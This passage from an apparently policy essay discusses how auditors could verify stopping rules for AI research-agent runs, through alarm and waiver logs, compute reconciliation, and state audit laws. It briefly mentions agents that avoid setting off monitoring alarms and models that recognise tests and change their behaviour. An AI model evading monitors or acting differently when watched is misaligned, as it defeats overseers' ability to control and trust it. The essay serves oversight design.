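The auditor would then need records of every alarm, including who dismissed it and why, and of every waiver, including the reason and the new limit. The auditor would also need the computers' billing and scheduling records to check that the registered runs account for all the computing that agents used. If they account for only 90%, the lab would have to explain the other 10%. Software could compare each run's actual end with its registered limit. For OpenAI's 30-minute rule, it could check how long each alarm stayed open before staff paused the work or dismissed the alarm.

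A person would still have to judge whether each dismissal was reasonable. If staff wrongly dismissed 5 alarms out of 100, an auditor who examined 20 at random would have a 68% chance of seeing at least one mistake. That is probably enough to make managers careful if a single bad case goes into a public report.

Some stopping rules are much easier to audit than others. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem of models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. An auditor might therefore be unable to confirm that a model was below a danger threshold. An auditor can check whether a run ended after 22 days without relying on the model's honesty, as long as the agent can't alter the records. Rules that rely on alarms fall in between, because an agent may be able to avoid setting them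 off. METR and Redwood Research found one such weakness at OpenAI.

Finally, the auditor needs the authority to publish its conclusion. Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, such as security flaws and research methods. But an auditor could report how many runs exceeded their limits, how many of those had a proper waiver, and whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's view, without revealing what the agents were working on.

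The Illinois audit will supply part of this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. If the developer's framework contained limits on runs, those controls would include how it handles waivers.

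The developer still keeps much of the control, however. It can make the auditor work on its premises and forbid copying or even note-taking. It also publishes the report itself, with redactions, up to 30 days after receiving it. The law doesn't require anyone to register a stopping rule in advance. Because the audit is annual, a violation in January 2028 might not become public until 2029. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, a penalty that arrives a year late still has 91% of its deterrent effect, but an annual audit can't interrupt a dangerous run.

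Evaluators inside a company can work faster. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic is the best existing example of access combined with publication, despite Anthropic's redactions. But METR measured the pace of research and did not check whether individual runs had kept to a limit. Evaluators with continuing access could also check individual runs if the company gave them its logs of alarms and waivers. Unless a law like the one Amodei has proposed passes, they will need the company's invitation, which it can withdraw.

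No existing arrangement provides for registering a stopping rule in advance. OpenAI's proposed safety cases come closest, because staff would write them before continuing a training run, but they stay inside the company and don't cover ordinary work by research agents. New York may be able to fill this gap without a new statute, because the office that enforces its current law can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. The office could try asking developers to file a stopping rule before each of their largest agent runs.
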